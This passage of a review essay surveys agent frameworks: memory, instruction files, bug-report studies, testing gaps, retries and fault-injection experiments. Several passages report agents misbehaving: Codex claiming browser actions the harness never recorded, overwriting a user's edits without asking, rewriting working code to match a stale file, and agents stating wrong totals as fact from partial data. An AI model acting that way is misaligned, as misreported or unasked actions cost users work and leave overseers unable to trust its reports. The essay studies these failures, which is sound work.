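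The agent did about as well when given the complete records of earlier runs, solving 39.6% of tasks. It needed 113 steps per task instead of 184 with A-Mem, probably because the records included working details that A-Mem had dropped. But it read 32.9 million input tokens instead of 6.5 million, so it could still cost more, depending on how much of the history the provider caches.

Other results on memory in coding agents are mixed. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) cites an average gain of 4.7 points on SWE-bench Verified from storing lessons by subtask. In *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), reminding a small Gemma 4 agent of its last finding made no measurable difference.

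### Instruction files in the repository

Many teams use a simpler form of memory, a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the harness puts in the prompt at the start of each session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested such files with four combinations of agent and model, on 300 SWE-bench tasks and 138 new tasks from 12 less well-known repositories. On the new tasks, files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, and files generated by a model lowered it by about 2. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of file was. Generated files raised the cost by 20% to 23%, and developers' files by about 19%.

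The agents did follow the files. They used the package tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. But the tests checked whether the code worked, so agents got no credit for following conventions that don't affect the result. The success rate also doesn't measure whether the files made the code easier to maintain, which is a common reason for writing them. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no gain in correctness in three Python repositories, but one way of supplying the files reduced unnecessary runs of the full test suite.

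Agents follow these files, so an outdated one can do damage. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the file specified one convention and the code used another. In one example, the file specified print statements, but every module used a logging library. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol for a total of 320 runs. Without further guidance, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

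The likely cause is that harnesses give the model the file as an instruction but the code as a tool result. Developers train models to trust tool results less, as a defense against prompt injection. Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code over the documentation when the two conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and all tests passed.

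This sentence works when the file is outdated, which was true in every project they built. In the payment rewrite, the code could be outdated instead. The engineer may have updated the file at turn 30 while half of the code still retries three times, and an agent given this sentence would probably copy the old behavior into the gift card code. Teams would do better to date their rules and note which ones the code doesn't follow yet.

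### Whether longer windows replace framework memory

Some of this evidence supports the view that better models and longer context windows will make framework memory unnecessary. GPT-5-mini with a long context window beat every memory system in MemoryAgentBench, though most of those systems ran on a weaker model. Models with million-token windows coped with compaction when their progress was saved to disk. For a single repair in a well-kept repository, a company probably doesn't need a separate memory product.

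The case is weaker for work that spans many runs, because the March decision must still be stored between them. Sending everything also costs more. At the prices in the earlier caching example, keeping a million tokens of project history in every prompt would add about $59 to a 50-turn repair, while retrieving ten 512-token chunks at each turn would cost about $2.60 at full price.

Stronger models haven't solved correction either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 detected that the file and the code disagreed, but it had no reliable way to determine which one the team had meant to change. A framework can supply that information if it records when each rule was made and what it replaced. None of the frameworks in MAFBench recorded this by default.

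These experiments barely test deletion, since they measure which fact an agent uses, not whether the other one is gone. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, lists one kind of deletion as an open problem for coding agents. When a team reverts a code change, the agent should also lose the memories it derived from that change. Otherwise, the shop could revert a faulty payment fix and the agent could propose it again the next day from its own notes.

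## Bug reports and developer discussions

The experiments on cost, coordination and memory tested for faults that researchers had thought to look for. Developers run into other faults, such as an installation that breaks after an update, and often report them on GitHub, where most frameworks publish their code.

### How researchers turn reports into data

A developer who hits a problem can report it publicly by opening an issue on the project's GitHub page. Whoever fixes the problem submits a proposed code change, called a pull request, and usually links it to the issue. Researchers can then compare the reported problem with the code that caused it.

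Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, collected bug reports paired with their fixes from LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents. They took closed issues with a bug label that maintainers had marked as completed, and searched each issue's history for a linked pull request. This gave 820 candidates as of August 11, 2025. More than half came from LangChain, so they kept a random 100 of its 419 issues and checked the resulting 501 by hand. After they removed duplicates, reports of several bugs at once and fixes to side tools, 409 fixed bugs remained, including 146 from AutoGen.

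Two researchers independently labeled each bug's symptom, cause, location and trigger. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of labels on which they agreed and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.68 in the first batch and at least 0.89 in later ones, after they refined the categories. This shows that two people can apply the categories consistently, but another team could still define them differently.

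Bug reports and developer discussions can't give a failure rate, because researchers see only the number of reports, not the separate factors that produce it. For one kind of fault, that number is roughly N × f × s × r × c, where N is the number of runs, f the share of runs with the fault, s the chance that somebody notices it, r the chance that they report it, and c the chance that the report passes the study's filters. Suppose a framework crashes in 1% of runs and silently returns a wrong result in another 1%. If users notice every crash but only a tenth of the wrong results, and are equally likely to report either once they notice it, the study will contain ten times as many reports of crashes as of wrong results.

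### What developers discuss

Wang and colleagues studied developer discussions instead of fixes, so their data include complaints that never led to a repair. They collected 8,710 threads from 1,575 agent projects, identified ten common frameworks, and sorted the problems into four groups: logic, tools, performance and versions.

Logic problems include runs that don't end properly. In about 8% of cases, tools or agents called each other repeatedly until a step limit stopped them. Tool problems include rate limits, permission errors and missing libraries. Performance problems include memory faults. Some frameworks keep the conversation history in the server's temporary memory by default, so a restart erases it. When several threads query the same knowledge index, one can overwrite another's state.

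The paper's introduction attributes 25.6% of problems to termination, 14% to tools and 25% to performance, but its results section gives 21.63%, 25.61% and 16.03%. The results section is probably more reliable. Subtracting its shares for tools, performance and versions (23.53%) leaves 34.8% for logic as a whole, which matches the paper's statement that logic causes more than a third of failures. The introduction's 25.6% for termination may be the figure for tools.

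Even these percentages are rough, because GPT-4 reduced each thread to one sentence before the researchers classified it. They checked 500 of these summaries, about 6%, by hand. The prompt also asked the model to count how often each kind of information occurred, and models of that generation often miscounted. The study is therefore better evidence for the existence of these problems than for which one is most common.

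Wang and colleagues also report that 96% of the projects in the top quarter by GitHub stars combine two or more agent frameworks. That would be about 378 projects, but their table counts only 199 uses of the ten frameworks across all 1,575 projects, so at most 99 projects could have used two or more of the ten. The 96% must be based on a broader definition of a framework or apply to a smaller group of projects.

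### Version conflicts and unstable interfaces

Combining frameworks is common, but it causes problems. Two Python frameworks in one program usually have to share a single copy of any library they both use. One such library is Pydantic, which checks that data has the expected structure. LangChain's move from Pydantic 1 to Pydantic 2 broke many builds, according to Wang and colleagues. CrewAI accepts only specific versions of Pydantic and of LiteLLM, a library that connects to many model providers, so developers often can't install it alongside another framework.

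A framework can also break code written for its own earlier versions. AutoGen 0.4 had a completely different architecture from version 0.2, and the change split its community and led to several competing packages.

*When Agents Fail* reports similar problems in agents that developers built with frameworks. It covers 1,268 bug-related posts and code snippets, most from Stack Overflow. In its category for problems with libraries and their interfaces, conflicting or missing requirements caused 62% of the bugs. LlamaIndex alone released more than 140 versions in 2024.

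A team can protect itself from unexpected updates by recording the exact version of every library and installing only those versions. This doesn't help if two frameworks need incompatible versions, and it delays security patches until somebody updates the list. LangChain's promise of no breaking changes before version 2.0 should reduce the problem, but LangChain made it after Wang and colleagues had collected their data. None of these studies measures whether conflicts became rarer afterward.

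### Causes and triggers of 409 fixed bugs

Zhang and colleagues sort the causes of the bugs into five groups:

| Cause | Bugs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programming faults | 212 | 51.8% | AutoGen closed a search connection too early, so later tool calls failed |
| Faults specific to agents | 88 | 21.5% | A SmolAgents prompt gave a manager agent the wrong parameter name, so it couldn't delegate |
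| Documentation | 51 | 12.5% | CrewAI's planning feature needed an OpenAI key even with other models, but the documentation didn't mention it |
| Libraries and environment | 47 | 11.5% | A required library was missing or incompatible |
| User error | 11 | 2.7% | A user configured the framework incorrectly |

Of the 88 agent-specific faults, 48 arose between the framework and the model. For example, a model can send a tool call in fragments, which the framework must join. LangChain couldn't do this for Qwen3 because the later fragments lacked the tool's name and identifier. Another 24 faults left the model with the wrong context, such as missing messages or outdated state. The other 16 involved orchestration. In one, an AutoGen workflow with several loops stopped before any agent had started, which would be a serious problem for an agent that must edit, test and edit again.

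The most common symptom, in 54% of the bugs, was an exception, an error that interrupts the program. In another 11%, the framework failed to install or start, and 10% produced unexpected output. Fourteen bugs caused the framework to ignore a user's setting without warning. For example, one LangChain user requested four GPUs, but the work ran on the CPU.

The reports on 273 bugs had enough detail to identify a trigger. Configuration helped trigger 92% of these bugs, most often through the choice of model or the definition of a tool. Operations such as calling a tool or saving an agent helped trigger 37%, and the content of the input or the model's reply helped trigger 21%. A test suite that uses only one model with default settings would therefore miss many of these bugs.

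Zhang and colleagues then checked whether 35 of the bugs also affected other frameworks, using versions current in early 2026. Sixteen had a counterpart in at least one other framework. They chose many of the 35 because the bugs involved features that frameworks share, so the proportion for all bugs is probably lower. Still, a bug report for one framework is a good source of tests for another.

### One bug from trigger to fix

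AutoGen issue 6116 involves system messages, the standing instructions that a developer sends along with the conversation. AutoGen could reach Google's Gemini models through the same client code it used for OpenAI's. The online shop's agent might run on this setup with two system messages, first "Never edit the refund code" and then "Explain every change in one paragraph."

1. AutoGen puts both messages in the request and sends it to Gemini.
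2. The service accepts the request, so AutoGen raises no error.
3. Gemini responds only to the last system message, so the agent works without the rule about refunds.
4. The agent edits the refund code. An engineer who checks the trace finds both instructions in the request and may conclude that the model disobeyed.
5. The maintainers add a check before the request goes out. If the model's name starts with "gemini-", AutoGen merges all system messages into one.

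An ordinary unit test would probably have missed this bug. Such tests usually replace the model with a simulated one to save money and get repeatable results, and a simulated model ignores messages only if programmed to. Once the maintainers understood the bug, they could easily test for it by checking that a request to Gemini contains a single system message.

The fix is also narrow because it depends on the model's name. If a company reached Gemini through a service that used a different name for the model, the agent could still lose the first instruction. Zhang and colleagues also mention Anthropic models that reject requests with several system messages, so the same input causes a visible error with Anthropic and a silently dropped instruction with Gemini.

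### Bugs that depend on the model's reply

Some bugs appear only after the model gives a particular reply. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for these bugs in LangChain, CrewAI and two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI. They narrowed 32,373 issues to 3,037 bug reports that involved a model call and had enough discussion to analyze. Of these, 255 (8.4%) described bugs that depended on a specific reply.

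Silent errors were the most common symptom, with 108 cases. In one, Codex compacted a long conversation, lost the record of the files it had already edited, and made a new plan as if it had just started. In another, Codex reported that it had opened a browser's developer tools and inspected a network request, but the harness had no record of either action. A user could discover this only by comparing its report with the log of tool calls.

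The model most often triggered failures by ignoring an instruction (67 cases), passing an unexpected argument to a tool (62) or replying in the wrong format (49). The result depended on the harness. After an unexpected argument, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases, Gemini-CLI fell into a retry loop in 13 of 29, and CrewAI displayed a raw error in 5 of 7. In CrewAI issue 668, the model tried to ask a coworker agent a question but left out the coworker's name. CrewAI passed an empty value to the tool, and the user saw only a Python message about a "NoneType" object. If CrewAI had checked the argument first, it could have prompted the model for the missing name.

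Users blamed the harness for such bugs or proposed a change to it in 168 of the 255 issues. They submitted pull requests in 114 of these, and developers merged a fix in 43 of the 114. Developers and users directly disagreed about where the fix belonged in only 19 issues. In one, Codex overwrote a user's edits without asking, and the user suggested checking the file's version before each change. An OpenAI developer answered that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level." More often, developers responded without settling where the fix belonged.

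Chen and colleagues found 67 cases in which the model ignored an instruction. Developers merged a change to the harness in 11 of them and blamed the model in 22. Zhang and colleagues' study counts only fixed framework bugs, so it will miss most cases like these. Chen and colleagues' counts are uncertain because each issue had only one initial annotator after a shared pilot.

### Where bugs appear and what developers request

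*Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the largest set, 5,669 bug reports and 809 feature requests from AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain, LangGraph and MetaGPT. It assigned each one to a stage in an agent's life cycle, such as setup, taking in information or interaction with other agents. It placed 92.3% of the bugs in the "self-action" stage, but this stage includes reasoning, planning, tool calls, memory and task execution. That is most of what an agent does, so the figure is little help to an engineer deciding where to look. The same is true of *When Agents Fail*, which places 57.1% of Stack Overflow bugs in the "agent core".

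*When Agents Fail* also links symptoms to components. Two-thirds of endless loops came from the planning component, and just over half of cases where an agent forgot the conversation came from the memory component. Judging from the percentages, however, these results rest on only about 9 and 15 posts, respectively.

Nearly half of the feature requests ask maintainers to improve an existing function. The most common motives are more flexible workflows (18.5%), easier development and deployment (16.8%) and support for more models (15.7%). Lasting memory accounts for 6.8%, and reliability and security together for only 3.1%. Developers may care more about reliability and security than this share suggests, because someone who loses work when a run fails is more likely to file a bug report than a feature request, and people often report security holes privately.

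### Which faults recur

The five studies use different categories, but some of the categories roughly correspond. The table shows the percentage of each study's cases that fall in the closest matching category. Some rows are causes and others are symptoms, so one bug can belong in several rows. Zhu and colleagues' figures come from a sample of 1,000 reports, and those for *When Agents Fail* come from Stack Overflow.

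| Fault | Wang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | *When Agents Fail* | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version conflicts and changed interfaces | 23.5 | 8.6 | 12.0 | 14.1 | Excluded |
| Mismatched formats between model and framework | – | 11.7 | 9.4 | 3.6 | 19.2 |
| Memory and context | Part of 16.0 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Loops, stopping and order of steps | 21.6 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 16.5 |
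| Crashes | – | 54.3 | 5.5 | 60.6 | 27.8 |

The crash figures depend heavily on how each study defines a crash. Zhang and colleagues count any exception, while Zhu and colleagues count only failures that stop the program or its core functions, and classify 76% of cases as "incorrect functionality". The choice of frameworks doesn't explain the difference. Without SmolAgents, Zhang and colleagues' data cover the same four frameworks as the sample, and exceptions still account for 166 of 328 bugs, or 51%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that many framework bugs are silent, but their broad "incorrect functionality" category could also include failures with a clear error message.

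Most reported bugs are ordinary software faults. Programming mistakes, poor documentation and library problems account for 76% of Zhang and colleagues' cases. The most common programming mistake was failing to handle a special case, as when AutoGen gave PowerShell code the wrong file extension and then rejected it. Maintainers can find such bugs with conventional tests.

*When Agents Fail* lists five bug types as unique to agents: unreadable model output, requests the model can't fulfill, references to moved or missing modules, unavailable services and insufficient computing resources. Only the first two seem specific to agents, since any program that relies on outside libraries and services can have the others. These two and faulty prompts together make up 15.8% of the paper's Stack Overflow bugs, below the 21.5% that Zhang and colleagues classify as agent-specific. The true proportion may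 be higher, because these faults are more likely to go unnoticed.

This evidence on the maturity claim is mixed. Memory faults appear in every study, but usually as a small share of reports. Error-handling faults are common if the category includes missing special cases and unchecked tool arguments. Scalability is hard to judge because few people report problems that appear only under heavy load. The data are also unsuitable for measuring security because Zhu and colleagues removed security warnings that described no observed failure. Version conflicts are a large category in every study that counted them, but the usual list of weaknesses omits them.

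### Which parts go untested

*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined unit tests, small automatic checks of individual pieces of code, in 39 frameworks and 439 applications. More than 70% of the testing effort went to tools and workflows, which behave the same way every time. Less than 5% went to the part where the model plans, and about 1% of tests involved prompts.

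Developers rarely used methods designed for variable output, such as DeepEval, a library for scoring model responses. They more often loosened ordinary tests, for example by checking that an answer contains a certain item instead of matching a whole sentence. Hasan and colleagues recommend prompt regression tests, which rerun a fixed set of cases after a prompt or model changes. Without them, a provider's update can make an agent worse while every existing test still passes. But the 1% figure may exaggerate the gap, because prompts are a small part of the code and a team may evaluate them outside its unit tests.

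Maintainers often fix a bug without adding a test that would catch its return. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 51% of fixes outside the documentation included such a test. The rate was 47% for code that connects to models, 45% for code that manages memory and data, and 31% for the infrastructure that runs the agents.

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how thoroughly developers test ten popular agents, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. On average, the tests ran only 44% of the lines that depend on model output. When the researchers inserted artificial faults into this code, the tests caught 34% of them. The results ranged from 4% for RD-Agent, a research agent, to 71% for Kimi Code. Xiong and colleagues argue that this code gets too little attention, but the tests covered only 49% of lines in the projects as a whole, so low coverage is largely a general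 problem in these projects.

They also built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for this code. It found 122 bugs in the agents' latest versions, of which 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper appeared. On a set of 250 older bugs, it caught 43 (17%), while the best general-purpose test generator caught 2.

Tests of single components also miss faults that arise when components interact. Dai and Shin (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 open-source agent projects and found that most quality checks cover basic functions and restrict risky actions. They call for tests of whole workflows that combine untrusted input, tools and saved state. In AutoGen issue 6746, for example, the first query worked, but leftover state made the workflow end too early on the next one. A test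 that starts a new agent each time would miss this bug.

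## Tests of error recovery and repeated runs

Tool calls will sometimes fail even in a well-tested framework, because the services agents depend on can time out, reject requests or return bad data. The task can still succeed, depending on how the framework and the model respond.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, a 100-step run finishes without an error only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the framework catches 90% of failures and retries each of those steps once, a step fails for good only when the framework misses the failure or the retry fails too. The probability of that is 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.00109, so all 100 steps succeed in about 90% of runs (0.99891¹⁰⁰).

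Most of the remaining risk comes from failures that the framework does not detect. Unlimited retries would raise the success rate by less than one percentage point, while detecting 99% of failures instead of 90% would raise it to 98%.

However, real steps are rarely independent, and a retry often hits the same fault as the first attempt. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, classified failures reported on GitHub for 1,774 MCP tool servers. Of the 13,824 failures whose duration they could classify, 91% were permanent, meaning they recurred until someone fixed the cause. If retries could fix only the other 9%, the 100-step run would succeed about 40% of the time, barely more often than without retries. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because people are more likely to report a fault that persists.

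Long runs can also be more reliable than the formula predicts when failures are clustered. If every failed step comes from a database that is down during 1% of runs, the average step succeeds 99% of the time, and 99% of whole runs succeed too.

### Success once and success every time

Agents' results also vary between runs of the same task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 33%.

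Pass@k suits a bug fix if a test suite can pick out the good attempt, while pass^k suits an agent that issues refunds, since every run affects a customer. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) notes that real runs often aren't independent. If an agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest, both measures are 80%, and running it again won't solve any more tasks.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. They turned off random sampling where they could, so much of the remaining variation came from sources such as the load on the provider's servers. Their consistency score for a task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task the agent solves in four of the five runs scores 0.36. A task it solves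 every time scores 1, but so does a task it never solves, so the score means little without the success rate.

Consistency was low for every model. The newest ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, didn't reliably improve on both sets of tasks, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents mostly chose the same kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders.

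*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found a much larger benefit from a stronger model. It ran two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, three times each on cases where the agent had to find the root cause of a fault. The share of cases solved in some runs but not all fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol, while the share solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points. The two studies may differ because diagnosing a fault is a narrower task than open-ended web research, where a slightly different search can send the agent's research in another direction.

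Inconsistency may also be a sign of error when nobody knows the right answer. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), which covers 1,140 runs of six models, results were correct 90.2% of the time when agents used their tools in a consistent sequence and 61.2% when they didn't. Easy tasks could explain part of this difference, because agents tend to be both consistent and correct on them.

### A deployment that times out

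Suppose the engineer accepts the fix for the double charge and tells the agent to deploy it. The deployment command installs release 417 of the shop's software and then refunds every customer who paid twice. It finishes after 70 seconds, but the framework stops waiting after 60 and returns a timeout error to the model. The model treats this as a failed deployment and runs the command again. Installing release 417 twice does no harm, but every affected customer gets a second refund.

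The framework detected an error here but couldn't determine what had happened. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) points out that a failed tool call can come from a wrong argument, an unavailable service, or a malformed reply that the agent's software didn't check. The right response is to correct the argument in the first case, wait in the second, and reject the reply in the third. A timeout is harder to handle because it shows only that no reply arrived in time.

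The usual remedy for temporary faults is a few retries with growing delays, such as 1, 2 and 4 seconds, which give an overloaded service time to recover. But retries at several levels multiply. If the tool's own software, the framework and the model each make up to three attempts, one step can cause 27 calls.

Google's ADK 2.0 can retry failed steps automatically. In the setups that Iannillo and colleagues tested, however, OpenAI's SDK and LangChain's ready-made agent had no built-in retries for failed tool calls and left the model to decide whether to retry. In the reasoning they examined from a third design, the model never distinguished permanent faults from temporary ones. One run called the same failing tool 12 times in a row.

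A termination rule limits such loops. LangGraph stops by default after 25 steps, or about 12 rounds of model and tool calls. But a limit that is too low makes healthy runs fail. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), which allowed 15 tool calls per run, 23% of the runs without an injected fault reached the limit. Stopping also leaves earlier actions unresolved. If the run ends just after the timeout, the engineer still has to find out whether the refunds went out.

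### Checkpoints and resumption

If a server crashes during a deployment, an agent framework can resume from a checkpoint, but it has to determine which steps to run again. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) compared three frameworks' documented behavior with their actual behavior. The main tests used fixed sequences of steps without a language model and counted how often each action ran.

| Framework | What the documentation says about completed work | What happened after a crash or restore |
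|---|---|---|
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | It doesn't run again | Completed steps ran again |
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | The framework reuses saved results | A completed task ran again, although its result was saved |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Part of a step may run again, so developers must make it safe to repeat | As documented |

LangGraph did reuse saved results when a run resumed after a pause for human approval, so a developer who tested only such pauses could wrongly conclude that crashes were safe too. A fourth framework, pydantic-graph, couldn't resume at all after a crash in the middle of a step.

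Khan also had several processes resume the same paused LangGraph run at once. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the approved action. If an engineer's click on "Approve" reached two servers, the shop could deploy twice, a fault much like its original double charge. Adding a check in the shared database let one process continue and blocked the others. These tests used releases from July 2026 and didn't measure how often such failures occur in practice.

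### Actions that are safe to repeat

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Installing release 417 is idempotent, but paying a refund isn't. If the payment service supports it, a framework can make refunds safe to repeat by sending a unique key with each one. The service stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result without paying again.

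This protection can fail if the model writes the second request differently. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) warns that the repeated request may then have a new effect instead of duplicating the old one. A key computed from the request would also change, so the framework should assign the key when it first records the action and reuse it for every retry.

An agent can avoid duplicating an action without knowing whether the action happened. Xu (2026) tested this in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* by injecting crashes, lost replies and other faults into an agent runtime. Every configuration received the same requests, which two models had written in advance. In 200 crashes and repeated deliveries, the full system never repeated an action, while each of the simpler versions repeated actions 117 times. Another version kept the idempotency keys but didn't check the target system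 after a crash. It caused no duplicates, but after all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened.

The full system processed about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. It also marked an action as finished only if the record was complete, so 75 of 100 trials remained unresolved when Xu caused record writes to fail. These safeguards make sense for refunds but would be wasteful for reading files.

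If a service doesn't support keys, the agent can check the outcome before it retries. In the example, it would query the server for the running release and the payment service for existing refunds. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, combined such checks with keys in a LangGraph agent that used a small Gemini model. With the most frequent faults, duplicates occurred in 20% of runs, compared with 72% and 76% on two tasks for an agent that retried blindly.

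The comparison favors the method because the other agent was told to retry without checking. Each figure also comes from only 25 runs in a simulator. Some duplicates may have remained because the simulator could delay showing a completed change, so an agent that checked too early would wrongly conclude that nothing had happened. In a separate test, an agent that checked but never retried did about as well as one that did both.

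If the second refunds have gone out, the agent needs a compensating action, which offsets an earlier one. Database researchers developed this idea for long transactions under the name "sagas". Each step in a saga has a matching action that the system can run if a later step fails. Reinstalling release 416 would offset the deployment. Recovering a refund is harder, since the customer may have spent it. Developers have to define these actions because a framework can't determine what would offset a refund. The fault-injection experiments below don't measure how well agents carry out compensating actions.

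### What failed traces show

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) is an influential early classification of failed runs. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks and sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification of the result. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) reports that experts developed the categories from traces and a language model then applied them on a larger scale. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the original paper's conclusion that better base models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy".

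A behavior that is common in failed runs may not cause the failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to newer models and found that Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. A framework that stopped every run with a repeated step would stop many runs that would have succeeded.

Language models are also inconsistent at identifying causes. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why runs had failed, and that incorrect runs often ended without an error signal. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) had two models sort 216 runs by behavior. The models agreed on only 67% of the runs, but on 94% when they compared final answers with known correct ones.

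### Injecting faults into tools

In a fault-injection experiment, researchers cause the failure themselves, so they know what went wrong and when. Kaynar and colleagues gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. Each task had an alternative route to the answer. The researchers injected nine types of fault, including timeouts, denied permissions and incomplete data. The experiment totalled 2,100 runs.

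| Model | Correct answer (%) | Honest failure (%) | Wrong answer stated as fact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6 | 26.9 | 5.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9 | 18.1 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0 | 48.4 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9 | 55.2 | 25.9 |

Agents admitted failure in 78% of runs when a file's permissions blocked access, but they stated a wrong answer in 38% of runs when a tool returned only part of the data. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue. The actual total was $48,750. The rate of wrong answers with partial data is probably above 38%, because the injected fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 partial-data runs.

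Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with ordinary code that compared each answer with the tool results. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and confident wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. This improvement was expensive because the monitor called its model an average of 6.4 times per run. The code alone can't catch the revenue error, because the rows the agent received do add up to $32,000.

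Kraishan measured whether agents noticed a fault separately from whether they recovered. Six models attempted 24 tasks in 1,920 trials. The agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked correctly. For two models, an added instruction to check every tool result made no measurable difference.

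Recovery in this experiment meant reaching the same final state as an earlier run without a fault. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, and only a missing tool clearly reduced the match rate, to 39.9%. With wrong values the rate was 60.4%, but this measure can miss the harm they cause, because an agent that reads a wrong balance and reports it to a customer leaves the final state unchanged.

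Other experiments also found that silent faults do more damage than explicit ones. *When Tools Fail* (2026) reports that recovery was 37% lower for silent faults. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), corrupted results lowered success by 26 to 39 points on 118 data tasks across LangGraph, SmolAgents and AutoGen. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents under 12 types of fault. The best agent passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Agents usually failed by confidently using wrong data rather than by crashing.

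Iannillo and colleagues compared frameworks directly by running 25 tasks with OpenAI's SDK, LangChain and a loop that plans before each round of actions. They injected faults in the proportions they had found on GitHub, and the average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. LangChain finished 95% to 97% of its runs and OpenAI's SDK 88% to 95%, depending on the model. The researchers suggest that a framework's error handling matters more than the size of the model.

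The evidence for this is weak. The differences between frameworks were barely significant at best. The planning loop also made more tool calls, so it encountered about four times as many faults per run as the other two. The scores don't measure recovery well either. Since most of the faults were permanent, the best response was sometimes to say that the tool wasn't available, but one agent that did so and offered an alternative scored zero. Another agent scored 9.8 for doing a unit conversion from memory, without calling the tool.

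### Whether stronger models recover without help

Some of these results favor stronger models. DeepSeek-V4 recovered more than three times as often as the smallest Llama model. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiment, most models did almost as well with injected faults as without them, but the test software retried failed calls before the agent saw an error. It injected a fault into 20% of calls and then made up to three attempts to recover, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, so the agent saw faults in only 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The result is better evidence that automatic retries work for temporary faults than that models can manage without retries.

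Other comparisons found little or no benefit. In Kraishan's experiment, models that reason at length before acting noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their ordinary versions. They changed their plans 10.4 points more often and recovered about equally often. Iannillo and colleagues found no advantage for a 120-billion-parameter model over a 20-billion-parameter one, though their data can't rule out a modest effect. *When Tools Fail* estimates that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task performance does. The largest of these experiments used small or older models, so the strongest current models may do better.

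Stronger models should help most when they already have evidence of a fault, such as a fuel level that exceeds the tank's capacity. *When Tools Lie* (2026) tested three mathematical agents with corrupted tool results. The agents differed mainly in how often they checked, from 69% to 91% of the time, and 95% to 100% of their checked answers were correct. Recovery was easy, however, because repeating the call returned the true value. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a warning about a bad result helped only if it also listed tools the agent could use to recover. A framework that reports an error without offering an alternative may therefore do little to help an agent recover.

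After the timeout, the agent gets the same error message whether or not the refunds went out, so even a better model can't infer which happened. The agent needs a way to query the payment service. A strong model may do this on its own, but only if the developer has given it a suitable tool.

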